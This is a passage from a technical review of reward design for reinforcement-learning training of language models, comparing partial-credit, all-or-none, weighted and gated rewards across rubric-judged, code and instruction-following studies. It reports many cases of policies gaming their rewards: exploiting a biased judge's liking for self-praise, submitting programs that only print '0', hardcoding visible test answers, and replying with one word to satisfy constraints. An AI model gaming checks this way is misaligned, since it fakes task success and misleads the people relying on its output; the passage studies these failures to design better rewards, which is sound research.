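The added criterion raised the weighted sum's score by 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did, without lowering coverage. Combining the criterion with an overall mark recovered about 18 of the 28 lost points, close to the sum of the two separate gains, so the two explanations look complementary. However, the comparison overstates the support for the missing-criteria explanation, because the new criterion covers almost the same thing as the test.

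It may also explain why tripling the weight of critical criteria failed. A long answer can meet a criterion for including an emergency referral and still bury the referral halfway down. If no criterion covers the referral's prominence, giving more weight to mentioning it doesn't help.

Judge bias can also cause reward hacking even when the rule for combining criteria doesn't contribute. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge. An answer earned a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The score without the bonus showed whether the answers were really improving.

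In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, training with an unmodified judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The policies found the blessing after about 70 steps, the special words after about 90 to 120, and self-praise after more than 450. They found a feature sooner when it tended to appear in answers that were already good. Wang and colleagues suspect that hacking did not occur in the other two settings because the feature was too rare for the policy to find in time.

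The bonus in CHERRL applies to the whole score, so grouping the criteria would not remove it. Comparing the training judge with a stronger one can miss a fault in the rule for combining criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out criteria at random during training, measures hacking as the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. If both judges agree on every criterion, there is no gap, even when the weighted sum favours an answer with the wrong diagnosis.

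### Why the results differ

The studies differed in how they required criteria to be met together. In AdvancedIF and the hard-gate version of GEAR, the judge scored each criterion separately and a formula then withheld credit based on those verdicts, so the verdicts had to be accurate. Meta's team trained its judge on human evaluations, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GEAR used a general-purpose model with eight billion parameters as its training judge. Its HealthBench rubrics averaged about 11 criteria and 11 dependencies, so one wrong verdict could cancel credit for several other criteria.

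ProRubric's judge instead gave one verdict on each whole group of criteria, so errors from separate verdicts did not multiply. But judges sometimes pass answers that meet only part of a joint requirement. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, 36% of the wrongly passed criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. An all-or-none group may therefore work more like a lenient overall mark, which would help explain why partial credit, all-or-none groups and a single mark gave such similar results in medicine.

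The tests also favour different rules. AdvancedIF gives no credit for an almost complete answer. HealthBench coverage adds up many criteria, so it rewards breadth. The benchmarks in the GEAR study also give credit for partial success. The appropriateness test has only about two criteria per conversation, so a policy has few easy points to offset a bad decision. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully answers cover research questions, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9. A user who wants an exhaustive survey might reasonably prefer the weighted sum.

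The number of criteria that must be met together also matters, because it affects how often the policy succeeds. AdvancedIF's single-message tasks have 7.4 criteria on average, and the model met all of them 60.7% of the time before training. If failures were independent, it would have passed each criterion about 94% of the time. An all-or-none reward gives such a model plenty of successes and failures to learn from, provided the training tasks are about as hard as the test.

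A medical checklist of 30 criteria is a much larger group to require together. At 94% on each criterion, only about 16% of answers would meet them all, and the medical model was far weaker than that before training. When ProRubric rewrote the whole checklist as one group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards, which gave the policy no training signal. Coverage was lower than with several groups, but appropriateness was the same. A third of the sets still contained different rewards, which suggests that the judge was not strictly enforcing every item.

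Smaller groups give more frequent rewards, but only some criteria belong in the same group. Lv and colleagues tested this by connecting the criteria in each rubric at random while keeping the number and types of dependencies the same. On their 500 HealthBench conversations, the random version scored 55.8, the weighted sum 56.7, and the version with meaningful connections 62.9.

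## Experiments with program-checked criteria: partial credit or every test passed

Computer code allows a cleaner comparison than rubrics do because a program can check every criterion. A unit test runs the submitted code on one input and passes it only if the output is right. Confident wording and extra length can't change the result, so this largely removes judge bias. Researchers can compare an all-or-none reward with a pass-rate reward, which is the share of tests passed and so an equally weighted sum of the test results.

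Programming problems often have many tests. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 101 per problem in CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. A correct program passes every test for its problem, so the results are far from independent. Programs therefore pass them all much more often than they would if the tests were independent, in which case almost none would.

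The main experiments count a problem as solved only if the code passes every test. This scoring favours the all-or-none reward, as AdvancedIF's did, but it is easier to justify here because a sorting program that fails on some lists is not finished.

### Faster early learning, no better at the end

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three open models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. They trained all three models with GRPO and also trained one of them with RLOO, which compares each program with the rest of its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved on the first attempt and within 16 attempts.

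| Model and method | First attempt: all-or-none | First attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: all-or-none | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model did clearly better early in training with the pass-rate reward than with the all-or-none reward, but the difference disappeared as training went on. By the end, first-attempt scores under the two rewards were within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four comparisons, and the all-or-none reward was 2.2 points ahead in the fourth. When success within 16 attempts was counted instead, the all-or-none reward led by about two points in all four. Li and colleagues do not report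 repeated runs, so the smallest differences mean little.

Partial credit did not help the model solve a different set of problems either. When the DeepSeek model was trained with GRPO, the versions trained on the two rewards had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems. Both solved 2,650 and both failed 774. Of the remaining 97, each version solved about half that the other failed.

The early lead was weaker under RLOO, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If three programs pass 50% of the tests and a fourth passes 54%, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would give a fully correct program when the other three scored zero. RLOO gives the best program an advantage of 0.04 in the first case and 1 in the second. GRPO can therefore amplify small gains in the pass rate when few programs pass every test.

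Li and colleagues also tried two variants on the DeepSeek model. One gave harder tests more weight, with difficulty estimated from the pass rates of the DeepSeek model and two others. With this variant, the model solved 40.4% of problems on the first attempt and 55.3% within 16 attempts. The other variant used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the all-or-none reward for the rest, and the model solved 40.6% on the first attempt and 57.8% within 16. Neither clearly beat the all-or-none reward alone. The weighted variant imitates a reward that Xiaomi used for its MiMo model, but Xiaomi has not published all the details, so Xiaomi's version might do better.

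### Why more frequent rewards did not help

Li and colleagues found that programs often passed only some of the tests, so the pass rate added information that an all-or-none reward would miss. Among groups whose rewards were not all identical, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates. The researchers then examined what the policy learned from these differences.

The researchers took an early checkpoint of the policy and 392 problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. A stronger model supplied a correct program for each problem. One small GRPO update based on the 16 pass rates barely changed the policy's probability of writing the correct program. When the researchers added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, the update raised that probability noticeably.

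With partial credit, some updates based on a single program made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so they largely cancelled out. The all-or-none reward produces no update on groups in which no program passes every test. The cancellation therefore explains why partial credit helped so little, but not why it sometimes did worse than the all-or-none reward.

Li and colleagues next had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. It classed programs as helpful if a small repair might fix them, and as harmful if they relied on a different core algorithm, a trick that suited the tests, or a method that was too slow. On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), training pushed the policy towards at least one harmful program and away from at least one helpful one.

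One of these problems was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that divided enormous whole numbers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program took a more promising approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The pass-rate reward reinforced the brute-force program and discouraged the other.

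The 57.4% figure depends on the judge, which was used for this analysis but not for training. With different instructions, or with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share ranged from 21.5% to 41.9%. A group of 16 programs counts if it contains just one of each kind, so even 57.4% doesn't mean that most updates went in the wrong direction overall.

### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues identify another weakness of the pass rate. Most tests for a typical problem are easy, so easy tests largely determine the score. They counted a test as easy for Qwen3-8B if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. By that measure, over 90% of the tests were easy on 53% of the problems in TACO, another collection of programming problems.

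In their example, a problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Reward | Weight of an easy test | Weight of a hard test | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 0.150 | 0.670 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Weighted by difficulty, divided by the number of similar tests | 0.0015 | 0.067 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

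A still scores higher when a hard test is worth more than four times as much as an easy one, because there are ten times as many easy tests. B scores higher if each weight is divided by the number of tests of similar difficulty. The Levels scheme in Tanzania made a similar correction by giving each skill a fixed budget.

Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, adds this corrected partial credit to an all-or-none reward. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve problems in up to four attempts, with feedback after each, and compared several rewards. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks.

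| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-none, standard GRPO | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Pass rate | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Difficulty weights | 35.2 | 30.3 |
| Corrected weights | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| All-or-none plus pass rate | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| All-or-none plus difficulty weights | 35.1 | 30.6 |
| All-or-none plus corrected weights (VeRPO) | 40.4 | 33.1 |

The plain pass rate again did slightly worse than the all-or-none reward. VeRPO beat standard GRPO by 8.8 points on Codeforces, but only part of that gain came from partial credit. VeRPO also gives a larger all-or-none reward for solving a problem in fewer attempts and does not divide by the standard deviation. With those changes but no partial credit, the model scored 34.7, so the corrected partial credit added about 5.8 points.

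When the model had only one attempt, VeRPO beat the all-or-none reward by much less, an average of 1.3 points across six benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained only in that setting, which may partly explain why their difficulty weights made no difference.

*RefineRL* (2026) changes the shape of the reward instead of the weights. It runs the tests in order and sets the reward to the square of the share passed before the first failure. With ten tests, passing the second adds 0.03 to the reward and passing the tenth adds 0.19, so the policy gains most by finishing the problem.

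### Problems the model has never solved

The best case for partial credit comes from problems that the model never fully solves, so an all-or-none reward has nothing to reinforce. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created such problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have seen solutions in its earlier training. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a particular sequence of colours. The model Qwen3-4B solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

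Training with the all-or-none reward produced no progress. With the pass-rate reward, the model made some early progress but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Sun and colleagues then used the pass rate only as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-none reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. That share then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved all the held-out puzzles in the family.

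The warm-up worked by making it possible, though still rare, for a program to pass every test. Each training step used 768 programs, so a 0.1% success rate would produce about three full passes every four steps. GRPO strongly reinforces a rare pass.

Partial credit was not enough on a harder family of puzzles, where the pass rate rose a little and then stalled, and no program ever passed every test. An alternative to partial credit was to train the model first on other puzzles. A family that involved matching patterns prepared it for the colour-sequence puzzles, but one of similar difficulty that involved comparing numbers did not. A designer who can't find a suitable set of easier problems can still use partial credit, since it needs only the existing tests.

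The result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' two-stage variant, which brought no benefit, but their models could already solve many of the training problems, so some attempts earned the all-or-none reward from the start. Still, Sun and colleagues found that a warm-up made training faster and steadier on a puzzle family where the model had a small chance of success. The puzzles within each of their families also share a strategy, so a model that discovers it can solve hundreds of them. A mixed collection of programming problems has fewer strategies that apply so widely.

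### Rewarding code that merely runs

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tested a looser form of partial credit than a pass-rate reward, which requires some correct output. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve competition problems in Lua, a programming language with relatively little training data. A program earned 1 for passing every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave the wrong output.

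The policy learned to collect the 0.2, often by announcing a "draft" answer and submitting a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0". On held-out problems from the same source, the two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained with the all-or-none reward. On a separate benchmark, they solved 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The second gap is less certain because two other all-or-none runs with the same main settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

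The shortcut, printing "0", earns 0.2 every time. Suppose half of the policy's serious attempts crash, and let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected reward of a serious attempt is then p + 0.2(0.5 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, which exceeds 0.2 only if p is above 12.5%. The partial reward therefore encourages the shortcut most on hard problems, where designers most want to offer it.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the tests shown in the prompt. The models then tended to write the expected answers directly into the program. A correct program must run without errors and pass the visible tests, but a program can do either without attempting the task.

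*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives even more credit for preliminary steps. Its correctness score is 0.2 for valid syntax, rises to 0.4 if the program runs without an error, and reaches 0.6 if it prints anything, so a program that only prints "0" would earn 0.6. The last 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. In a pilot with 20 prompts per model, one of the trained models wrote a single program that passed at least one test, and the others wrote none. The paper doesn't compare the score with an all-or-none reward, so the pilot can't show whether partial credit helped.

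### Meeting the constraints without answering

Programs can also check some instructions about ordinary text, such as a limit on word count or a rule about punctuation. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that combine a request with such constraints. The usual reward is the share of constraints met, regardless of whether the response answers the request.

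The researchers trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. On the IFBench test, the average share of prompts whose constraints the models satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the answers' quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four words with the "!?!?" marks but didn't define them. Another user asked what a piece of code did and required that the answer repeat no word more than five times. The model replied with only the word "config".

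Both answers met their constraints, so the checking programs made no mistake. An all-or-none reward would not have helped, because it would also give these answers full marks. The problem is the list of criteria, which leaves out the main purpose of the response. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of decline in whatever the reward omits.

The problem also appears in released models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version with further reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. Those models had also trained on other tasks, so the comparison isolates the effect of the constraint reward less cleanly than the researchers' own experiments do.

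#### A correction based on likelihood

Yoon and colleagues' correction, CALIF, estimates whether a response still addresses the request by calculating how likely the starting model would be to write it given the request without the constraints. The one-word reply "config" would be unlikely after a request for an explanation. Before training, the starting model writes two reference answers to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. Their average log-likelihoods per token (a word or part of a word) set the lower and upper ends of an acceptable range.

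| Likelihood of the response, given the request alone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the range | Share of constraints met |
| Within the range | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if the response meets at least one |
| Above the range | 0 |

The upper limit is necessary because a model can make text more likely by making it more predictable. When the researchers gave a larger bonus for higher likelihood without an upper limit, the smallest model's responses became highly repetitive, and their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The model's quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than with the constraint reward alone.

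With CALIF, the five configurations satisfied the constraints on 34.6% of prompts, with an average quality score of 4.59. The method kept the answers as good as before training but lost more than half the gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the lost gain had little value, since it came from answers like "config". Where training turned a failed constraint check into a pass, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points under the usual reward and 0.28 under CALIF.

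The quality scores reintroduce a judge, but tests with detailed rubrics support the same conclusion. Across three such benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the usual reward did so in 14. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model was a poor substitute for CALIF. On the smallest model, the penalty that fully preserved quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2% to 23.0%, while CALIF raised it to 28.8%.

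### Passing every test with a wrong program

Unit tests can also have gaps, so a program that fails only on untested inputs earns the full reward under both the pass-rate and the all-or-none rule. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this a false positive and treats reward hacking as the special case in which the model actively exploits the evaluation, for example by finding the official solution online.

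Gaps in test coverage are common in some training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 software repairs from a set used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the bug report described.

Adding tests catches more wrong programs but can also reject correct ones. For one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 20.3% to 3.0%, but also cut the share of correct programs accepted from 100% to 80.5%. *Auditing Reward Hackability* found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models failed the correct fix. A correct program that fails one such faulty test loses its whole reward under the all-or-none rule, but only a small part of it under the pass rate. *Robust Code RL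 via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) combines stronger tests with partial credit.

Better tests do not necessarily produce a better model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with either the original tests or a much larger set, using five random seeds. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, with no detectable corresponding gain on held-out problems. The larger set removed the inflation but did little to improve the model's ability. The model was small and the tasks were basic, so gaps in the tests might matter more for models that are better at finding them.

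*SpecBench* (2026) studied coding agents on longer projects, where the agent can see some tests but not others. Adding visible tests for combinations of features helped when the agent could build those combinations but lacked feedback. But on a C compiler project, the extra tests widened the reward-hacking gap by 25 percentage points, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected parts of the code.

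## Experiments with weights and gates set by the designer

Many training runs combine a main criterion, such as a correct answer, with a few secondary ones, such as a length limit or a required format. The designer can change a secondary criterion's weight, gate it behind the main one, or change how the training algorithm scales it. Tripling the weights of the critical criteria did not improve the medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but that checklist had about 30 criteria. It is easier to see why a weight can have so little effect in runs with two to five rewards.

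### Normalizing before or after adding

GRPO normally adds up the rewards and then standardizes the total within each group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, shows that this can discard information about how many criteria an answer meets. In its example, a group contains two answers scored on two pass/fail criteria, and the first answer meets neither. The second gets an advantage of +0.71 whether it meets one criterion or both, because dividing by the group's sample standard deviation cancels the larger gap. Training therefore pushes no harder towards an answer that meets both criteria than towards one that meets only one.

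Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization or GDPO, standardizes each reward separately and then adds the results.

| Criteria met by the two answers | Advantages, total normalized | Advantages, each reward normalized first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that they don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

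Separate normalization does not break every tie. Suppose two of three answers meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second, so each totals 1. The two sets of standardized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every answer still gets zero, although the paper gives this as a case where GDPO would produce a training signal.

The method also changes how much each criterion counts. After standardization, the gap between a pass and a fail is 1 divided by that criterion's standard deviation. In a group of 16 answers, the gap is 1.9 if eight pass and 4 if only one passes, so a rare success on a hard criterion counts about twice as much as a success on one that half the answers meet. The gap is also 4 if 15 pass, so a rare failure on an easy criterion counts just as much.

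Liu and colleagues first tested the method on tool calling, where a model has to call the right functions and wrap its output in a fixed format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% on accuracy and 80.7% on correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A simpler way to distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 2) is to remove the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. With that change, accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never learned the format and scored 0% on it.

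### Cutting the weight on length

The same researchers then trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn. In the training curves they show for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score in about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

To make correctness the priority, they kept its weight at 1 and cut the weight on length. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of answers that were correct and the second is the percentage that exceeded the length limit. "Gated" means the length reward counted only if the answer was correct. Before training, 55.4% of the model's answers were correct and 85.6% exceeded the limit.

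| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Without the gate, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then fewer than 5% of answers exceeded the limit.

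Part of the explanation for GRPO is that standardizing the total often cancels the weight. If every answer in a group is wrong, the total is the weight times the length score, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight. The same happens if every answer is correct. The weight matters only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

That cannot explain the GDPO column, because GDPO applies the weights after standardizing. A more general reason is that a short answer always earns the length reward, while the extra reasoning in a long one raises the chance of being correct by only a limited amount. Suppose a policy can either reason at length or stay within the limit, with the following chances of solving three problems.

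| Problem | Solved at length | Solved within the limit | Weight above which shortening pays, no gate | Weight above which shortening pays, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 94% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Moderate | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 2.00 |

On the hard problem without a gate, long reasoning earns 0.3 on average and a short attempt earns 0.1 plus the weight, so the short attempt earns more at any weight above 0.2. All four tested weights exceed every threshold in that column. With the gate, a short attempt earns 0.1 × (1 + weight), which exceeds 0.3 only if the weight is above 2. The gated reward therefore shortens answers to easy problems while still letting the policy reason at length on hard ones.

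### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The results fit this account. With GDPO and a weight of 1, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4% and the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 4.9%. The untrained model averaged 68.0% accuracy, with 54.2% of its answers over the limit, so the gated policy was more accurate and exceeded the limit far less often.

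Liu and colleagues conclude that weights behave more predictably once the gate is in place. This is clearest with GRPO, where each cut in the weight increased the share of over-length answers. With GDPO, that share rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first cut and then hardly changed, and accuracy did not improve. A designer could use the weight to choose between those two levels, but not to set a level in between.

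GRPO gained less from the gate. With the gate, 29.2% of its AIME answers still ran over the limit, and it scored only 53.3%, below the untrained model. The gate and the normalization method therefore seem to have separate effects, although the researchers report repeated runs only for tool calling.

They also added a third reward in programming experiments, for code that runs without an error. Under GDPO, this cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests and also reduced it on the three other benchmarks. The evidence is too mixed to say that a third reward weakens the first. Adding it lowered the average share of tests passed on all four benchmarks under GDPO, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points, but raised it on three of the four under GRPO.

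### A search agent that learned to look thorough

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a practitioner's account of a weighted sum that failed during training. He trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Rewarding only correct answers had produced a policy that often answered from memory, so he used five components:

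- correctness, measured by how far the answer's words overlap with the reference answer (a score called F1)
- grounding, a reward for answers supported by the retrieved text
- a penalty for each search or extra turn
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

At step 500, the policy's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the outputs became too long and training collapsed. Verma suspected the length limit was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that the problem was the form of the reward, because every component gave reward whether or not the answer was right. New weights would only change which combination of easy components the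 policy exploited.

His remedy was to multiply the four behavioural components by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + g × (grounding − penalties), where g = F1 × sigmoid(F1).

The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function, and g rises from 0 for a wrong answer to 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1. If the behavioural components add up to 0.4, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0.4 under the plain sum and 0 under the gate. A fully correct answer gets 1.4 under the sum and 1.29 under the gate.

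Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking, and that a run without it did not collapse but did worse. He also warns that if F1 is close to zero on almost every attempt, the gate stays closed and the policy learns nothing about how to search. The designer then has to begin with imitation, partial credit or easier questions.

The formula's other weakness is that it also multiplies the penalties by the gate, so a policy that answers wrongly is not penalized for repeated searches or malformed calls. In a later chapter, on agents that operate websites, Verma recommends always penalizing invalid calls, unsafe actions and loops, and gating only the bonuses for efficiency and a good route.

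Verma acknowledges that the evidence for his account is uneven. He tried removing the components one at a time, but the run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, he paused the run without the search penalty at about step 250, and he had not started the run without the repetition penalty. Two evaluations of his best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he could not explain the difference. This 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall in the hacked run, so the fall is convincing only if both of its figures came from the same test procedure. He calculates that establishing a five-point difference between two set-ups takes about 16 runs of each.

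### Where separate normalization helps

Verma also tried standardizing each of the five components separately. He calls this group-decomposed policy optimization (GDPO) and distinguishes it from Nvidia's GDPO. None of the four variants beat the gated sum. One crashed or became unstable, one ran out of memory at about step 213, and one had learned nothing by about step 250.

He explains the result partly by correlation among the components. A policy that searched well also tended to ground its answers and have higher search costs, so the separate signals partly cancelled. He also says that standardizing put correctness on the same scale as a minor penalty for repetition, when he wanted correctness to dominate. Two of the four variants stopped for what may have been technical reasons, so the result is weaker than the "clean negative" he calls it.

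Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *BalCapRL*. They trained models to describe images, with graded rewards for precision (the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something visible), recall (the share of a reference caption's content that the model's caption covers) and good writing. They report that standardizing each reward before combining them worked better than ordinary GRPO, which treats a caption with 0.9 for precision and 0.3 for recall the same as one with the scores reversed.

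Here the designers wanted to balance the criteria. Their three-billion-parameter model improved on all three kinds of benchmark, and its score rose from 70.0 to 75.0 on questions that a reader should be able to answer from the caption alone. An earlier model, CapRL, scored 82.6 on those questions, but its captions averaged 403 tokens, compared with 175, and it did worse than the untrained model when judges compared captions directly. Separate normalization suits criteria that matter about equally. If one criterion should dominate, the designer has to restore its priority with a weight or a gate.

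Ye and colleagues also used a two-sided gate, which gave a caption the writing reward only if the ratio of its length to the reference caption's length was between a lower and an upper limit. A policy can raise recall by writing more and precision by writing less, so an upper limit alone would not have stopped it from raising precision with very short captions.

### Hard gates and soft gates

When correctness is pass or fail and a program can check it, a hard gate is simple and works well, as the mathematics results show. Graded scores are harder to gate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared the two kinds of gate in a method called group relative reward rescaling. It multiplies the task reward by

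1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length in the group).

With α at 0.33, the setting for mathematics and code, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so the policy cannot gain by shortening it. Li and colleagues show that for pass/fail rewards this is mathematically the same as a hard gate that applies the length penalty only to correct answers.

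The two differ when a reward model gives graded scores. In a test on chat, the researchers applied the length penalty only to answers that scored above a threshold. Every threshold they tried produced lower task scores than ordinary GRPO and shorter answers than the original model. To see a possible reason, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the penalty for an answer of average length is 0.25.

| Quality score | Reward, hard gate on the penalty | Reward, multiplied by 0.75 |
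|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Under the hard gate, making an answer slightly worse can nearly double its reward. A hard gate on a bonus instead raises the reward sharply when an answer improves past the threshold, but an answer just below the threshold gets none of the bonus. Verma recommends a smooth gate for this reason, although a summary table later in his book describes the successful gate as a hard one. A smooth gate also works better when verdicts are uncertain, as GEAR's results showed.

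The multiplied reward performed well in the main experiments. In the table, each cell gives the score and the average number of tokens.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 52.4 / 13,213 | 57.1 / 11,079 | 60.1 / 7,923 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.7 / 11,496 | 42.4 / 10,956 | 41.6 / 7,504 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard chat | 77.2 / 1,171 | 90.6 / 2,343 | 92.8 / 1,178 |

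By contrast, simply adding a length term to the reward lowered the task score at every strength the researchers tried, because the policy quickly made its answers very short.

The choice of α still matters. At 1.0, answers became much shorter but gained less in accuracy. Li and colleagues choose α in a short trial at the start of training, taking the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. For chat they used 0.00133, so doubling an average answer's length reduced its reward by only about 0.1%. Yet answers were half as long as under GRPO, probably because standardization magnifies small differences when the answers in a group have almost the same quality score.

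They also prove that no value of α is small enough to protect every correct answer. If all the answers in a group are correct, their advantages must sum to zero, so the longer ones get negative advantages for their length alone. Their method discards groups in which every answer has the top score.

### Gated rewards across several tasks

A gate controls what a failing answer can earn, but it doesn't restrict how secondary rewards rank the answers that pass. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies the consequences of this when one model trains on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing together. Each task has a primary reward and a gated reward for length, and writing also has a gated score from a reward model. An answer passes if its primary reward is at least one half. If it fails, its secondary rewards cannot exceed the primary one.

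They found two ways a gated reward can still mislead. When the primary reward is graded, a passing answer with a lower primary score can rank above a better one because it is shorter. When every answer reaches the maximum primary score, the secondary rewards alone determine the ranking.

Their example of the second problem uses GDPO and groups of eight answers. In one group, all eight answers are correct, but one has a length score 0.01 below the others and gets a combined score of −2.47. In another group, four answers are correct and four are wrong, and each wrong answer gets a combined score of −1.87. The correct answer with the slightly lower length score is therefore penalized more than the wrong answers in the other group.

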